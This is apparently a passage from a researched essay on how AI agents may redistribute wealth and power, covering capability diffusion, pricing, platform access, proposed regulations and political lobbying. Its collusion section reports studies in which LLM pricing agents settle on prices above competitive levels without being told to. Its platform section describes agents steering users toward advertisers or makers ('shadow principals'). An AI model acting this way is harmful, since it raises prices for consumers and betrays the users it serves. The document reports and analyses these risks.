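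The estimate covers only one company and tasks whose results are easy to check, unlike the results of most negotiations. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that its benchmark measure may exaggerate the real improvement and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny adds that the speed-up was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. With that speed-up, a six-month delay would be a gap of about 10 points. Epoch AI also found acceleration in three of four measures of capability, seemingly because of reasoning models, so the acceleration itself is less doubtful than its size.

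Outsiders cannot easily check METR's conclusion because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This makes the estimate weaker evidence. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic evidently thinks rivals would catch up faster if they knew its methods.

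### Five levels of access

The delay for open weights only partly determines how fast AI capability spreads, because most people use models that run on a company's computers. In late 2026, access looks roughly like this.

| Level | Example | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | Anthropic's internal models | The company's staff |
| Restricted | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research |
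| Paid | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Anyone who pays |
| Free | Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku | Anyone with an account |
| Open weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone with enough computing power, owned or rented |

METR saw data on three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. One of them may have been Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. If so, Anthropic's staff could have had it for up to four months before customers did. All the public estimates of how long AI capability takes to spread leave out this period before release.

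The restricted level probably matters little for trade, because Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model and differ mainly in Fable's strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. A hospital with access to Mythos shouldn't get better prices on bandages than one with Fable.

The difference between paid and free plans is larger. Anthropic's free plan doesn't include Opus, Fable, scheduled tasks, or the version of Claude that works inside a web browser, so free users can get decent advice but can have Claude do much less for them. The Pro plan includes Opus and charges extra for Fable. The Max and Ultra plans allow five and ten times as much weekly use as Pro, and customers can use half of that allowance for Fable.

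The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In figures that Anthropic published in November 2026, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of projects, and Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each on about 21%. A Pro customer who pays extra therefore gets a model that can do about twice as many of these projects as the one the plan includes, at least when Fable runs at the high effort setting used in the test.

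Fable was only 5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A small gap on a general index can apparently become very large on long, difficult projects, where one mistake may ruin the result. But the best agent of October 2025 managed just 2.5%, so the models that now look weak are about eight times as successful as anything available a year earlier. Leads over direct rivals can also be short. On 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it on the index.

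People don't need permanent access to the best model. Anthropic bills its personal plans by the month, so Maria could use a free agent for years and pay for the best one in the month she sells her house. This weakens step 4 for large, rare transactions. But she would have to realise that the better agent is worth paying for, and the participants in Project Deal didn't seem to notice when they had the worse one.

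### Prices and users

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen fast. Stanford University's *AI Index* reported in 2025 that matching GPT-3.5 on a standard test cost $20 per million tokens (the pieces of words that models process) in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. The price fell about nineteenfold a year.

More recent prices show strong competition but no clear trend. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scores about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 on one general index and costs about half as much. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax cut their prices again in October, and that MiniMax said its cut was 70%. Open models aren't always much cheaper, though. The investor Tunguz calculated in July that the cheapest leading open model cost about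 90% less than GPT-5.2, but the median one cost only about 15% less.

The best model available at any given time doesn't become cheap in the same way. Sharp and colleagues point out that more capable models usually charge more per token and that complex tasks use more tokens. Even so, a single negotiation costs little. An agent that uses 100,000 tokens at $10 per million costs $1, compared with the $30 at stake in negotiating the price of a bicycle. Cost is more of a barrier to running thousands of agents all day.

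Use is less equal than those prices might suggest. Anthropic's *Economic Index* found in September 2025 that a country with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% more Claude use per person. At that rate, a country with four times the income per person would use Claude about 2.6 times as much per person. But Sharp and colleagues also cite rapid growth of ChatGPT in low- and middle-income countries, which they attribute to an interface that only requires ordinary language. Both findings are about chatbots, and people may take up agents differently, since an agent that shops also needs a payment card and websites that allow agents. There is very little good data on agents, and Sharp and colleagues list agent use by income and region among the things researchers should start to measure.

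### Running more agents

Even if Maria and Tom eventually have the same model, Tom can still afford to run more copies of it, and for longer. How much this helps him depends mostly on whether the extra copies work on the same deal or on different ones.

For a single purchase, the returns shrink quickly. Say that sellers' prices for a desk are spread evenly between $60 and $100, and each agent gets a quote from a different seller, picked at random. With $n$ quotes, the lowest is on average

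$$60+\frac{40}{n+1}$$

dollars. One quote gives $80, nine give $64, and ninety-nine give $60.40. The first eight extra agents save Tom $16, and the next ninety save him only $3.60 more.

Extra attempts can help more when a task is difficult. If attempts fail independently, an agent that succeeds on 21% of freelance projects would succeed at least once in three attempts 51% of the time, which is better than Fable's 41.3%. But somebody must be able to pick out the good result, and copies of the same model will often fail on the same project for the same reason. In the research that Sharp and colleagues review, additional agents help more on harder tasks, and teams of different models do better than larger teams of similar ones.

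In the bargaining experiments, letting an agent think for longer barely changed the split, so Tom's money is probably better spent on buying many different things than on longer thinking. Ten thousand agents can handle ten thousand supplier contracts, and the last contract is worth about as much as the first until Tom runs out of capital or his own orders move prices. This is a real advantage for a large company, but it mostly comes from making more deals and doesn't get Tom a better price on Maria's desk.

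### Good enough, or better than the other side

One view is that small differences between agents stop mattering once an agent is good enough for the job. According to @IT, RedMonk's analysts take the closed models of November 2025 as one possible standard for "good enough" and think open-weight models reached it by April 2026, or July at the latest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

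Some customers appear to agree. Chinese models, many of them open-weight, went from 4.5% of companies' token use on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT. But OpenRouter is a service for switching between models, so it probably attracts customers looking for something cheaper. The figure also excludes companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

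The other view is that in a direct contest only relative capability counts. If Tom's and Maria's agents both improve by 10 points, the split between them has no obvious reason to change. Diffusion never closes the gap in that case, because Maria's agent will be able to do everything Tom's can do today in six months, but by then Tom will have a newer one. A lead that is renewed every few months can keep producing a gap in returns for as long as AI keeps improving, whereas a lead that fades moves only a limited amount of wealth.

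Both views seem right about different markets. The first fits groceries, phone contracts, flights and savings accounts. Once Maria's agent can reliably compare posted offers, she loses nothing if Tom has a better one. Absolute progress matters in these markets, so if Maria gets a capable agent a few months late, she shops slightly worse for those months.

When people trade houses, negotiate pay or order custom-made parts, the benefit of a better agent depends on how it compares with other agents, though it can affect only the part of the price that competition leaves open. In freelance work, it matters both whether an agent can meet the client's standard and how it compares with its rivals. A client may need only an acceptable translation, but when five bidders can all provide one, price and reputation decide who gets the job. On difficult projects that Fable can finish and Opus can't, the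 better agent has fewer rivals until the others catch up.

A lead in AI capability matters most in share trading. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. That helps anyone who wants a company's accounts explained, but a trading firm trying to beat the market would do better with a model that nobody else has, even for three months, and only the companies that train the models are sure to have one.

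## Which companies keep the gains from AI trade

Companies that train AI models have the newest ones before anyone else, but they may not keep most of the money made with them. Suppose Maria's agent saves her $30 on a bicycle. She could keep all $30, or lose some of it to the agent maker's subscription fee or the listing website's commission.

Competition limits what the agent's maker can charge. If a free agent would have saved Maria $25, she has no reason to pay more than $5 for one that saves her $30. Competition also limits what the website can take if she can find bicycles elsewhere. If she can't, the website could take nearly all of the $30, however many good agents compete for her business.

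### Competition among AI makers

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain why only a few companies might end up making the best models. Training a model is a huge one-time cost, while serving another customer costs little. If training costs $2 billion, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $20 from each, and one with 10 million has to recover $200. Customers' questions and complaints also give the company data on where its model fails, which helps it build a better model and attract more customers. The best AI can also speed up research on its successor, which METR thinks is already happening at Anthropic.

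But Korinek and Vipra described the market as fiercely competitive when they wrote, and it still was in late 2026. Anthropic's technical lead in November lasted about a week. OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models and indicated to investors that it might cut them further, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

OpenAI also reportedly told those investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. The Wall Street Journal reported that the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in one quarter to $16.96 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Anthropic grew this much even though ChatGPT had an early lead in users, and presumably in the data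 they produce, so the data feedback loop evidently isn't strong enough to keep rivals out.

This is decent evidence against one company winning everything, but much weaker evidence against two or three companies doing so, because leaders can change every month even in a market with very few sellers. There is also a legal dispute about how hard the sellers compete. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports on a proposed class action in which users accuse the leading AI platforms of breaking antitrust law by collaborating. The court hasn't decided whether they did.

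### The owners of Anthropic

Anthropic, one of these companies, listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83, and they closed that day at $97.17. Reports of its value range from $1.3 trillion to more than $2 trillion, mostly because the price moved during the day and some reports count options and notes that could later become shares. The Paypers gives $1.3 trillion at the close, counting only existing shares.

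Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). In Project Deal, the stronger agent's advantage was about $2.50 per trade. At that rate, it would take about 60 billion trades to gain as much as the founders' stake is worth, or about seven trades for every person alive.

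Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.7%, all in non-voting shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. At the closing price on the first day of trading, those stakes were worth roughly $185 billion and $175 billion. Both companies also sell Anthropic computing power, so they get paid even if a price war wipes out Anthropic's profits.

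The 980 million shares in the offering are about 7% of Anthropic. Khaleej Times cites an estimate that index funds will buy up to 30% of those shares by the end of the year, which would give many ordinary savers a small stake in the company. But those savers would be buying after the private-market growth that Trammell and Patel worry about.

A share price is only a forecast of profits. To earn a 5% return on $1.3 trillion, Anthropic would need a profit of $65 billion a year, nearly equal to its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. In the first half of the year it reported $1.6 billion of adjusted operating income on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors are betting on much higher profits later, but they aren't very sure of them. The Paypers reports that in early October prospective buyers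 thought the company might be worth $2 trillion, and that a month later some were considering $1.1 trillion.

The accounts contain a sign of the scale economies that Korinek and Vipra describe. Israel National News reports that Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on infrastructure and computing in the first half of the year, about 55% of revenue, and around $5 billion in the third quarter, about 30%. If the two figures cover the same costs, revenue is growing much faster than these costs. But this is only three quarters of data, and a more expensive round of training could reverse the trend.

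### Companies that adopt AI

A retailer or manufacturer that uses AI well might also keep the gains. The best-known evidence is *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024). Babina, Fedyk and colleagues used résumés to measure how many AI specialists American companies employed from 2010 to 2018. Companies whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation more than average increased their sales by about 20% more over the eight years. They grew mainly by creating new products, with no clear sign that they became more productive.

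The extra growth went mostly to companies that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. An extra 20% over eight years is about 2.3% a year. If two companies start with equal sales and one grows that much faster, it will have 54.5% of their combined sales after eight years and about 66% after thirty. At that rate, AI adoption could concentrate an industry, but only slowly, and only if the slower company never catches up.

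Those results are old. Before 2018, a company that wanted AI needed data scientists and a lot of its own data, which favoured big companies. Now a small company can rent an excellent agent by the month. This is much closer to Chen and Meng's commodity case, in which better AI reduces the advantage of firms with more assets. Ambitious companies may also have hired AI specialists but grown for other reasons. Babina and colleagues tried to account for this by using differences in the supply of graduates from universities strong in AI, but it is hard to rule out.

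More recent evidence shows smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (February 2026), a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four rich countries, found that about 70% of their companies used AI, but more than 80% saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Most of that period came before agents were very useful, so the survey is weak evidence of what agents will do. Repeating Babina and colleagues' study with companies that use agents would probably be the most informative next step on this question, but nobody seems to have done it.

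### How prices stay high without an agreement

The spread of capable agents has so far seemed to benefit buyers, but it can hurt them when the agents belong to sellers.

Suppose Maria and Tom both sell new desks, which cost them $40 each, and ten customers a day will pay up to $100. If both charge $100, each sells five desks and makes $300 a day. If Tom drops his price to $99, he sells all ten and makes $590, but only until Maria reacts. If she then cuts her price to $40 and keeps it there, neither of them makes any more money. Let $\delta$ be what a dollar of tomorrow's profit is worth to Tom today. He does better to leave his price alone if

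$$\frac{300}{1-\delta}\ge 590$$

which holds when $\delta$ is at least 0.49. With $n$ sellers, the threshold is approximately

$$\delta\ge 1-\frac1n$$

Software matters here because it reacts quickly. If Maria's program matches Tom's price cut within a minute, his extra sales last only a minute, and profits a minute from now are worth almost as much as profits now. In theory, even fifty sellers could then keep prices high. This is hard for competition authorities to deal with because the law mostly prohibits agreements, and Maria and Tom never have to communicate.

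In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing programs can learn to collude without being told to. They had simple trial-and-error learners set prices in a simulated market, with no way to exchange messages. The programs typically gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have earned. They learned to punish a price cut with a temporary price war and then return to high prices. But they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, far more than any real shop could devote to learning.

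Language models remove that obstacle. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents play a similar pricing game. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes their work as a study of high prices that nobody designed the algorithms to produce. The agents charged well above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Small changes in their instructions affected prices, which were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the prompt mentioned that undercutting a rival usually sells more. The agents' written plans often included the aim of avoiding price wars.

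The sellers in most such studies are nearly identical, unlike real sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain. In the desk example, Tom undercuts if his $\delta$ is 0.4, however patient Maria is. Having more sellers also raises the threshold for sustaining high prices. However, AI pricing is already spreading to large markets. The same paper notes that Delta Air Lines has said it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares.

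The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices. Margins rose only at stations that had competitors nearby. In an early version of the study, margins in places with exactly two stations didn't change if one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase took about a year to appear, which fits the idea that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other.

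When agents bargain over a bicycle, Maria loses if her agent is worse than Tom's, and a better agent fixes the problem. At the petrol stations, by contrast, drivers lost when the sellers became equally capable. But unequal sellers don't guarantee low prices either. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, 2023) studied online shops selling allergy medicines and found that some changed prices much more often than others. In its model, a shop with fast software can match any price cut almost at once, so slower rivals stop bothering to cut prices.

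Similar behaviour can arise in financial markets. In the square-root example, ten traders with the same 0.5% edge make a combined $13,500 a day if they compete, and $46,300 if they all trade cautiously enough to act like a single trader. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that learning programs can earn part of the extra profit from acting like a single trader without communicating. Their model extends Kyle's from one informed trader to several.

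When there is little noise trading, each trading program can detect from the price that another has traded too heavily, and the programs respond by trading heavily for a while. When there is a lot of noise, they can't detect this, but they still earn more than they would in a competitive market because they all learn badly in the same way. A program that loses money on an aggressive trade through bad luck avoids such trades from then on, even though they would be profitable on average. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". In both cases the market becomes less deep and prices contain less information. The study shows only that this could happen, because its traders are simple learners in a simulation. A more capable trader might notice that the others were trading too cautiously and exploit it.

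Buyers' agents could push down high prices by making it easier to find new sellers who charge less, but only if the agents can see those sellers' offers.

### Platforms that shut agents out

Amazon has the most public policy of blocking outside AI agents. In November 2025 it sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for users. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned that order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026).

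The appeal depended on what it means to "access" a computer under a US anti-hacking law. Comet runs on the user's own computer. Its assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on what to click. The judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's site, with the assistant as a tool. They called their holding narrow and left open what would follow if Perplexity had more control over the assistant. They also said in a footnote that Amazon could still restrict its own customers through its terms of service.

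In September, the appeals court declined to change its ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. The complaint also alleges that Perplexity told the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). In the latest ruling, on 1 December, a judge dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). The case is still open, and even if Perplexity wins on hacking law, Amazon wouldn't have to let Perplexity's assistant in.

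Amazon says it blocked Meta's Muse over security and consent, because the agent doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says that whatever users share goes into secure storage, so the agent can use it without seeing it. Perplexity, quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, offers another explanation for Amazon's behaviour, which is that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with." Both explanations can be true. Advertising brings Amazon $68.6 billion a year, nearly 10% of its revenue, according to UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store*. If agents that ignore advertisements did a tenth of the shopping, close to $7 billion a year in advertising revenue would be at risk.

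That makes a deal more likely than a permanent ban. Herrera (2026) reported in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* on 25 November that the two companies were negotiating, with advertising and search as the main difficulties. Amazon's chief executive has said the company might admit outside agents if there is a fair exchange of value, according to UA.News. If that means a fee, or advertisements that the agent has to take into account, shoppers will probably bear some of the cost.

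Shopify has opened a catalogue of a billion listings to agents, while eBay forbids agents that place orders without human review and has blocked some from browsing (The Paypers, *eBay limits third-party AI agent access*, 2026). Since September, Cloudflare has by default blocked agents from pages with advertisements on new websites that use its service, though site owners can change the setting (Engadget, *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, 2026).

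An agent that gets access may still not serve its user. It may steer the user towards whatever pays the platform or the agent's maker most, as sponsored search results already do. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for developers, advertisers and others whose interests an agent may serve without its user knowing. They expect advertisers to move money from websites to agents. Meta expects a small commission on Muse's purchases, which gives it a reason to prefer shops that pay one, though it may not act on that reason.

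Steering can also emerge without a deal between the companies. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which a platform and its sellers independently learn strategies that exploit the same biases in shopping agents. For example, if agents tend to choose products near the top of a list, the platform can put its most profitable products there and sellers can charge more for them.

### Four rules and the problems they address

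Researchers have proposed several rules for markets like these. Each deals with a different problem, and most of them work badly alone.

| Rule | Problem it addresses | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty | Agents that favour advertisers or their makers | Small biases are hard to prove |
| Interoperability | Platforms that block outside agents | Security, and the cost of serving agents |
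| Public basic agent | People with no agent, or a poor one | It would lose to better private agents |
| Matching agents of similar capability | Strong agents that exploit weak ones | Capability is hard to measure, and people can cheat |

A duty of loyalty would legally require an agent's maker to put the user's interests first, much as a lawyer must for a client. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for such a duty for companies that hold people's data. It would be hard to enforce because users may not notice small losses. Steering someone to a product that costs 3% more adds about $6.50 to a $218 order, and Project Deal's participants didn't seem to notice losses of two or three dollars. Regulators could test for steering by sending agents thousands of identical requests and checking whether shops that pay the agent's maker are chosen too often. Stocker and Lehr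 likewise think good governance depends on being able to measure what agents do. But a loyal agent can still negotiate badly. Sellers have agents too, and one that loyally maximises a shop's long-run profit is the kind that learns not to cut prices.

Interoperability would require platforms to deal with users' agents. Pattison and colleagues propose that people who may use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. Under their proposal, agents would identify themselves, and platforms would disclose how they treat agents and restrict them only to prevent concrete harm, by the mildest means that works. These principles depend on each other, because a duty to identify agents without a right of access would mostly help platforms keep agents out. Perplexity, for example, chose not to label its assistant because the label would have let Amazon block it.

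Platforms were fighting automated access before AI agents existed. In 2000, as Pattison and colleagues recount, a court stopped an auction-comparison company from crawling eBay, where the company's software generated about 1.5% of daily traffic. Platforms have some good reasons to object. Engadget reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that log in to bank accounts with customers' passwords, and The Paypers describes how Muse could keep second-hand goods off the market by repeatedly adding them to a cart. Platforms that lose advertising income could also raise their fees. Opening Amazon to Muse might move money from one giant company to another, unless smaller companies' agents get access on the same terms.

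A publicly provided agent would help people who can't afford a good one or don't know how to choose. At the earlier estimate of $1 per negotiation, fifty tasks a year for each of America's roughly 130 million households would cost about $6.5 billion, so cost isn't the main obstacle. Such an agent could do most of what people need for groceries, phone contracts and benefit claims, where an adequate agent is enough. It would help less with a house or a salary, because the other side could pay for a better agent. Many people also wouldn't want the government to see everything they buy, and a public agent would be useless on websites that block it.

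Matching agents of similar capability is the most direct response to the worry about unequal bargaining, and the least developed. In the closest proposal, *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that platforms could limit which agents and tools people bring to a negotiation. In their invented example, two companies each choose between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one, and the second company can add a tool that looks up market prices. Both choose the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the first company's payoff rises to 4.62 and the second's falls to 3.85.

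The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the company that wanted to check market prices is worse off. In a real market, the losing party could be the consumer. Madmon and Tennenholtz concede that bans may reduce efficiency, discourage innovation and encourage people to get around them. A platform would also need a trustworthy measure of bargaining ability, which is partly separate from general capability and which a page of instructions can change. Making competing sellers' agents more alike could also help keep prices high.

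Helping the weaker side seems better than limiting the stronger one. In the same example, both companies would do better than 3.90 if both used the strong model and neither used the tool, but neither wants to be the only one paying for the strong model. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that platforms could change such choices with fees and subsidies. A warning would be even simpler. If a website showed Maria that the buyer's agent is much stronger than hers, she could get other quotes or pay for a better agent for the month she sells her house.

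## How wealth turns into political power

A legislature would have to pass any of these rules, and companies that stand to lose money from a rule can spend some of that money on lobbying and elections. Step 5 of the argument is that wealth turns into influence in this way. Trammell and Patel note that two firms grow 60% to 80% of America's carrots without becoming a political danger, but they expect that a few people who owned most of the capital would have a worrying amount of political and military power.

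### Whose preferences become law

The best-known evidence comes from political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens collected survey answers on 1,779 proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002. He estimated what share of people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income supported each change, and checked whether the change happened within four years. In 2014, he and Page put the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups into one statistical model. Changes that four in five affluent people supported happened about 45% of the time, compared with about 18% for changes that only one in five supported. The average citizen's support made almost no difference once the model accounted for the other two groups.

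In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) argues that the data can't support this conclusion. Enns mainly criticizes Gilens's earlier method, which kept only the proposals on which rich and poor differed by more than 10 percentage points. An invented example shows how this filter can mislead.

| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of passing |
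|---|---|---|---|
| Small tax cut | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| Popular tax cut | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| Small benefit | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Popular benefit | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Among both tax cuts and benefits, a proposal with 20 points more support from the poor has a 10-point higher chance of passing. But when a researcher pools all four proposals, the average chance is 35% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor are in favour, so the poor seem to have no influence. For the rich, the pooled chance rises from 25% to 45% as their support grows. This pattern appears because the poor like tax cuts less than benefits, and tax cuts pass more easily for some other reason.

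Enns simulated laws on which rich and poor had equal influence, and Gilens's method still found almost no influence for the poor. But the corrected method found influence for the poor even in simulations where only the affluent had any. Preferences at the 50th and 90th income percentiles correlate at 0.94, too closely for these data to show which group politicians follow. The 2014 model doesn't solve this problem, because its results depend on an uncertain estimate of how survey errors are related. When Enns looked at the public as a whole, its support and the positions of business groups predicted about equally well which policies passed.

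The "affluent" in this research also aren't very rich. The 90th percentile of family income was about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the combined income of two teachers in Bakersfield, California. Worries about AI-mediated markets concentrating power are mostly about people much richer than that.

Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires ..."?*, asked Enns whether the political conclusion changes. Gelman pointed out that proposals still become law more often when the affluent like them more than the poor do, and found it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise a lot between the 90th and the 100th percentile. Enns agrees about the very rich but doubts that the first pattern shows an advantage for the affluent, since it includes proposals such as the 1986 Medicare cuts, which only 17% of the affluent wanted. In the invented example,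 the 10-point head start for tax cuts could come from billionaires, business lobbies or politicians' own opinions, and the surveys don't show which.

Other ways of counting also show small differences between the affluent and the middle class. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When do the rich win* used Gilens's data and found that the two groups agree more than 90% of the time. Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy* reports that the groups took opposite sides on 185 proposals and that the middle class got its way on 87 of them, or 47%. That is close enough to half that chance could explain the difference.

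*Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (Elkjær and Klitgaard, 2021) reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies. Together, they show that policy follows the preferences of the rich more closely than other people's, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the statistical model. Two results count against money as the main cause of the gap. It was no larger for economic policies, which the rich care about most, and it was smaller in the United States than in other rich democracies, even though American campaigns rely far more on private money. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2024) compared about 3,000 policy questions across countries, and campaign finance rules didn't explain the differences it found, according to PoliticsHome's *The professor will see you now*.

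So the evidence for step 5 is weak for the top tenth, and the step has hardly been tested directly for the top thousandth. Ordinary surveys reach too few billionaires to measure what billionaires want, so researchers have to rely on studies of what their money does.

### Campaign money

In general elections, campaign money seems to change few minds. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 49 field experiments on visits, calls, mail and other campaign contact, and its best estimate of the average effect on vote choice was zero. Contact did persuade voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. Early contact also persuaded voters, but the effect faded before election day.

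Television advertising has a larger effect on the vote in races that voters know little about. Comparisons of neighbouring counties in different television markets suggest that an advantage of 100 ads moves the vote by about 0.02 percentage points in a presidential election, 0.08 in a House race and 0.34 in a race for state treasurer. Primaries should be even easier to influence, because voters can't rely on party labels. Bird and Peress (2025), in the *Online Appendix to Estimating the Persuasive Effects of Advertising*, estimate that in the 2000 Democratic presidential primary, enough advertising for the average viewer to see it ten times was worth about 1.5 points if it was positive and 2.5 if it attacked the opponent.

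By 20 October 2026, AI groups had spent roughly $78.5 million on federal candidates, about 74% of it on primaries, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The groups belong to two opposing networks. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, got its money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Public First, which wants stricter oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

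Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed had won, with two races still undecided, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These win rates are weak evidence of the spending's effect, because Leading the Future often backed candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway.

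Individual races are a bit more informative. In a Manhattan primary, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. Public First spent almost twice as much, $15 million, supporting him, but he lost with 35% of the vote to the winner's 39%. Nobody knows how he would have done if neither group had spent anything. In Montana, a Republican who lost a primary by 30 points told the Los Angeles Times (*'I got crushed'*, 2026) that he couldn't compete with $877,000 of ads from a group that Brockman helped fund. The ads may well have hurt him, but 30 points is far more than the effect researchers usually find from ads.

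Winning candidates also don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. The campaign against Bores also caused a backlash. It mobilised safety advocates, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

None of these results can measure deterrence. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores may decide not to write an AI bill, and an unwritten bill doesn't appear in any data. Deterrence seems like the most plausible way for such spending to work, and the hardest to study.

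### Lobbying is cheap for the prize

The two networks together spent about $117 million, less than 0.1% of the value of the Anthropic founders' stake at the offering. NDTV Profit reports that Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections. The very rich could spend much more. The economist Gordon Tullock asked why there is so little money in politics, given what governments can hand out. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness* gives the example of American carmakers, who spent $70 million on lobbying in 2019 in a market worth nearly half a trillion dollars.

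In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2015) tracked 538 energy policies through the Congress of 2007 and 2008, 45 of which became law, and matched them with companies' lobbying reports. A group that lobbied alone would have to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points. The average policy was worth over $500 million to a group, so that change would be worth over $6 million. Kang estimates that the average return on lobbying was 137% to 152%, even though all the lobbying together changed the average policy's chance of passing by only 0.05 percentage points.

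The reports didn't show how much companies spent on each policy. Kang estimated this by assuming that companies lobby until another dollar stops paying for itself, so the estimated returns depend on that assumption. Still, the basic logic is convincing: when billions of dollars are at stake, an influence too small to see in most political data can be very profitable.

Lobbying may have a much bigger effect on a single large bill. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated that it lowered the Waxman-Markey climate bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. Companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. Lobbying also had diminishing returns, so a company with ten times the money doesn't get ten times the influence.

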